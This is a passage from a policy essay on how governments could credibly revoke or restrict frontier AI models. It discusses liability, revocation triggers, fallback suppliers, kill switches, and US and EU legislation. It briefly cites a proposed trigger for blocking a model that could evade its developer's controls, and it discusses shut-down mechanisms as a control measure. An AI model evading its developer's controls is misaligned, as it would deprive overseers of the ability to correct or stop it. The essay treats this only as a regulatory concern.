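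Large firms can raise a deposit more cheaply than small ones, so bonds favour incumbents. A firm that loses money when bad news arrives also has a reason to hide the news, as Cruise's conduct after its 2023 crash illustrates. A firm should therefore forfeit more for concealing an incident than for having one. No deposit that a company could afford would cover the worst harms people fear from AI, but liability could add to the deterrent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to give a developer's other obligations consequences. Lawmakers would still have to turn that principle into a workable standard.

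### Published triggers and procedures

A threat of revocation improves a firm's conduct only if good conduct makes revocation less likely. Suppose officials revoke licences with probability q whatever the firm does. The firm then earns 1.5(1 − q) − 1 per unit without safety spending and 0.2 less with it, so the spending lowers its profit at any value of q. Publishing the conditions for revocation ties the penalty to conduct, and published procedures, such as notice and a hearing, make it harder for officials to use the power against a company they dislike.

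In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had pitched a draft bill with narrow triggers to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators, whom the developers themselves could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

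A high threshold like this protects a company from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had just faced an order it considered arbitrary. But the threshold would also rule out revocation for anything on the scale of Cruise's crash, and officials would have to show that a disaster was imminent before they could act.

Even detailed definitions leave room for argument. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures of $1 billion and 50 people. It counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have cited those words in June, when it argued that other public models could find the same software flaws as Claude Fable 5. But the government could have replied that the text's explicit exception for public information covers only what people can get from a source other than an AI model.

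A trigger doesn't bind the regulator unless the law also removes its discretion. The July text would have required the Commerce Department to revoke the licence of an independent organization that evaluates developers if, for example, the evaluator's plan was materially misleading. The department would also have had to revoke the licence if models the evaluator had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the difficulty regulators face with developers could also arise with evaluators. If only two or three evaluators existed and every large developer needed one, the department would find it hard to revoke any of their licences.

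### Giving customers an alternative

If customers have a fallback, revocation disrupts them less. In the worked example, halving c from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the cost of stopping a firm of size 10 from 60 to 35. Harm of 50 would then exceed that cost, so the regulator would revoke, and the firm would have to grow past 16 to be safe from revocation.

A law could require a bank to keep a second AI model supplier under contract and switch to it once a year as a test. It could also require developers to keep an older model running for some months after launching a new one. Anthropic's older models served as fallbacks in June. Fallbacks may also reveal more faults, since in Burnat and Davidson's model customers who can leave have more reason to look for them.

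Customers would pay for duplicate contracts and testing. The fallback might also have the same fault or run in the same data centre, and it might not have enough capacity if thousands of companies named it.

Foreign models are a further problem, since some companies would choose a downloaded Chinese model as their fallback. Requiring fallbacks to be American would reduce this risk, but it would also guarantee business for the few American developers large enough to qualify.

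### Penalties short of a shutdown

A regulator that won't close a firm may still restrict part of it, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Suppose two of the firm's ten units cause half of the harm. Suspending those two prevents harm of 25 at a cost of 4, so the regulator will suspend them.

This may not be enough to change the firm's behaviour. Losing two units after bad news costs the firm 3 in revenue, so its average profit is 3.5 if it skips the safety spending and 2.7 if it pays, and it will skip it. If the regulator suspends four units instead, the firm loses 6. Its average profit is then 2 if it skips the spending and 2.4 if it pays, so it will pay. The regulator would still be willing to suspend four units, because that causes 12 of disruption to the public and prevents about 31 of harm. The penalty has to cost the firm more than it saves by being careless, and the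 disruption to the public has to be smaller than the harm prevented.

Officials may choose the mildest available sanction every time. A published schedule of escalating sanctions would help, with a second failure leading to a larger suspension unless the regulator gives reasons for an exception. The regulator should count failures per mile or per user, because a large operator will have more incidents than an equally careful small one.

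### Testing the off switch

A threat to stop a product is believable only if someone can stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

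Anthropic's shutdown of Fable showed that it could already do the crudest version of this. With a control that separated foreign users from American ones, its American customers would have kept access. A throttle, or a way to turn off one capability at a time, would also make partial penalties practical.

In the worked example, a fast switch reduces the harm that continues after the regulator decides to act, and one that shuts the service down in an orderly way reduces c. Regular drills would show which customers could not cope with a shutdown before an emergency happened. But drills would also interrupt the service, and any mechanism that can turn off a widely used model would be an obvious target for hackers. Officials could misuse the switch too, which makes published triggers more important. A switch also can't turn off copies that people have already downloaded.

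### American practice in December 2026

The federal government has shown that it can stop a model, but it has published few rules about when it will. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework in which developers work with federal agencies on national-security assessments. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The government's assessment is classified. One research project in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* aims to strengthen the order with independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners.

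Within a month, the government had nonetheless forced Fable offline and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

A more detailed framework followed in August, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework reportedly exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download.

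Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, which seems fair. After what happened to Fable, a developer that launched a powerful model against officials' wishes could expect to lose it, so it has good reason to ask first even though no law requires it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

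An informal system has some of the drawbacks of licensing without its main advantages. Companies cannot plan to meet conditions they haven't seen, and nobody outside can tell whether officials have relaxed those conditions for a favoured firm. Developers with good contacts in Washington have an edge over newcomers. But the government can still respond quickly to a danger that no rule anticipated, which has some value in a field that changes this fast.

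The reported exemption is odd if the aim is to keep control, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Officials may want companies to adopt American open models rather than Chinese ones.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three serious bills would have given the government legal power to block dangerous frontier models. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The Kill Switch Act is narrower.

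| Bill | Main requirement | Power to stop a model | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with testing by independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | Draft published 2 December 2026; emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
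| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Introduced July 2026 and since revised; July text set 180 days for regulations and a year for company safety frameworks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems | Homeland Security can order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

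Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the way the Food and Drug Administration handles medicines. The regulator decides before anyone depends on the model, so a refusal deprives the public only of benefits it has not yet had. But every model has to wait, including the safe ones. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that a check before release is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which would have to keep up with every frontier release. The aviation regulator set a discouraging precedent in 2015 and 2016, when it used exemptions to approve thousands of drone operators that it could not supervise.

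The bills also differ on who should do the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organizations, which would have to be built up from very little, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its draft text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. FRONTIER was also bipartisan when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four cosponsors, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

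SAFE also contains something like a speed limit. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly their models become more capable, or on what goes into developing them. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator sets the limit from its own evidence, so the strength of SAFE's version would depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject a company's proposed limit. A model could also stay within a limit on capabilities and still gain a hundred million users in a month, which is the kind of growth that makes revocation difficult.

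Approval before release does not cover models already in use. The July text of FRONTIER partly covered them, because it required a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models. It also gave the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that might require a new risk assessment, which would give evaluators a last chance to object before the model could no longer be recalled. SAFE's emergency power is meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Kill Switch Act, by its nature, deals with running systems.

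SAFE's standards would not apply for the first 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay SAFE's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. It would also give every developer time to sign up customers before the standards apply. The emergency power would exist from the start, but officials would find it easiest to use against a model that few people relied on.

Size thresholds have a similar drawback. In FRONTIER's July text, independent assessment applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The threshold spares newcomers a cost that would entrench the incumbents. But it also means that assessments begin only once a company is large, when regulators would find it hardest to act on a bad result.

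None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still act if the federal government did not. An earlier Senate draft would have removed that possibility. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that combined a federal power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws. A single national rule is simpler to follow, but Austin's experience with Uber shows how a company that loses to a strict local regulator can benefit when a higher level of government takes over.

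Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another kind of limit in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would require outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This learning by waiting would happen before any customer depends on the next model. Koh and Sanguanmoo's results suggest that the wait should depend on what the evaluators find. A fixed period can end while the important tests are still inconclusive.

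David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Established companies can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. But the objection applies less to the waiting period, which would hold back the company with the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up.

### Europe's grace period

The EU's AI Act gives models that launched early more time to comply. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but a model already on the European market by then has until 2 August 2027 to meet them, while one launched later gets no extra time. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its power to enforce these duties began only in August 2026.

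The grace period probably does little harm for frontier models, because developers replace them quickly. Most companies will have moved to newer models, which get no exemption, well before 2027. A grace period would matter more for a product that stays in use for a decade, such as software in a medical device.

Even a deadline set in law can be postponed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, before most of them had taken effect. A company that had hurried to comply might reasonably doubt that the effort was worthwhile.

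Lawmakers could discourage a rush to market by exempting only products that were on sale when they announced a rule, instead of those on sale when the rule takes effect. A firm that launched in between would know it had to comply. But the final rule often differs from the first announcement, so some firms would build to the wrong standard, and others, including some with safe products, would wait until the text was settled.
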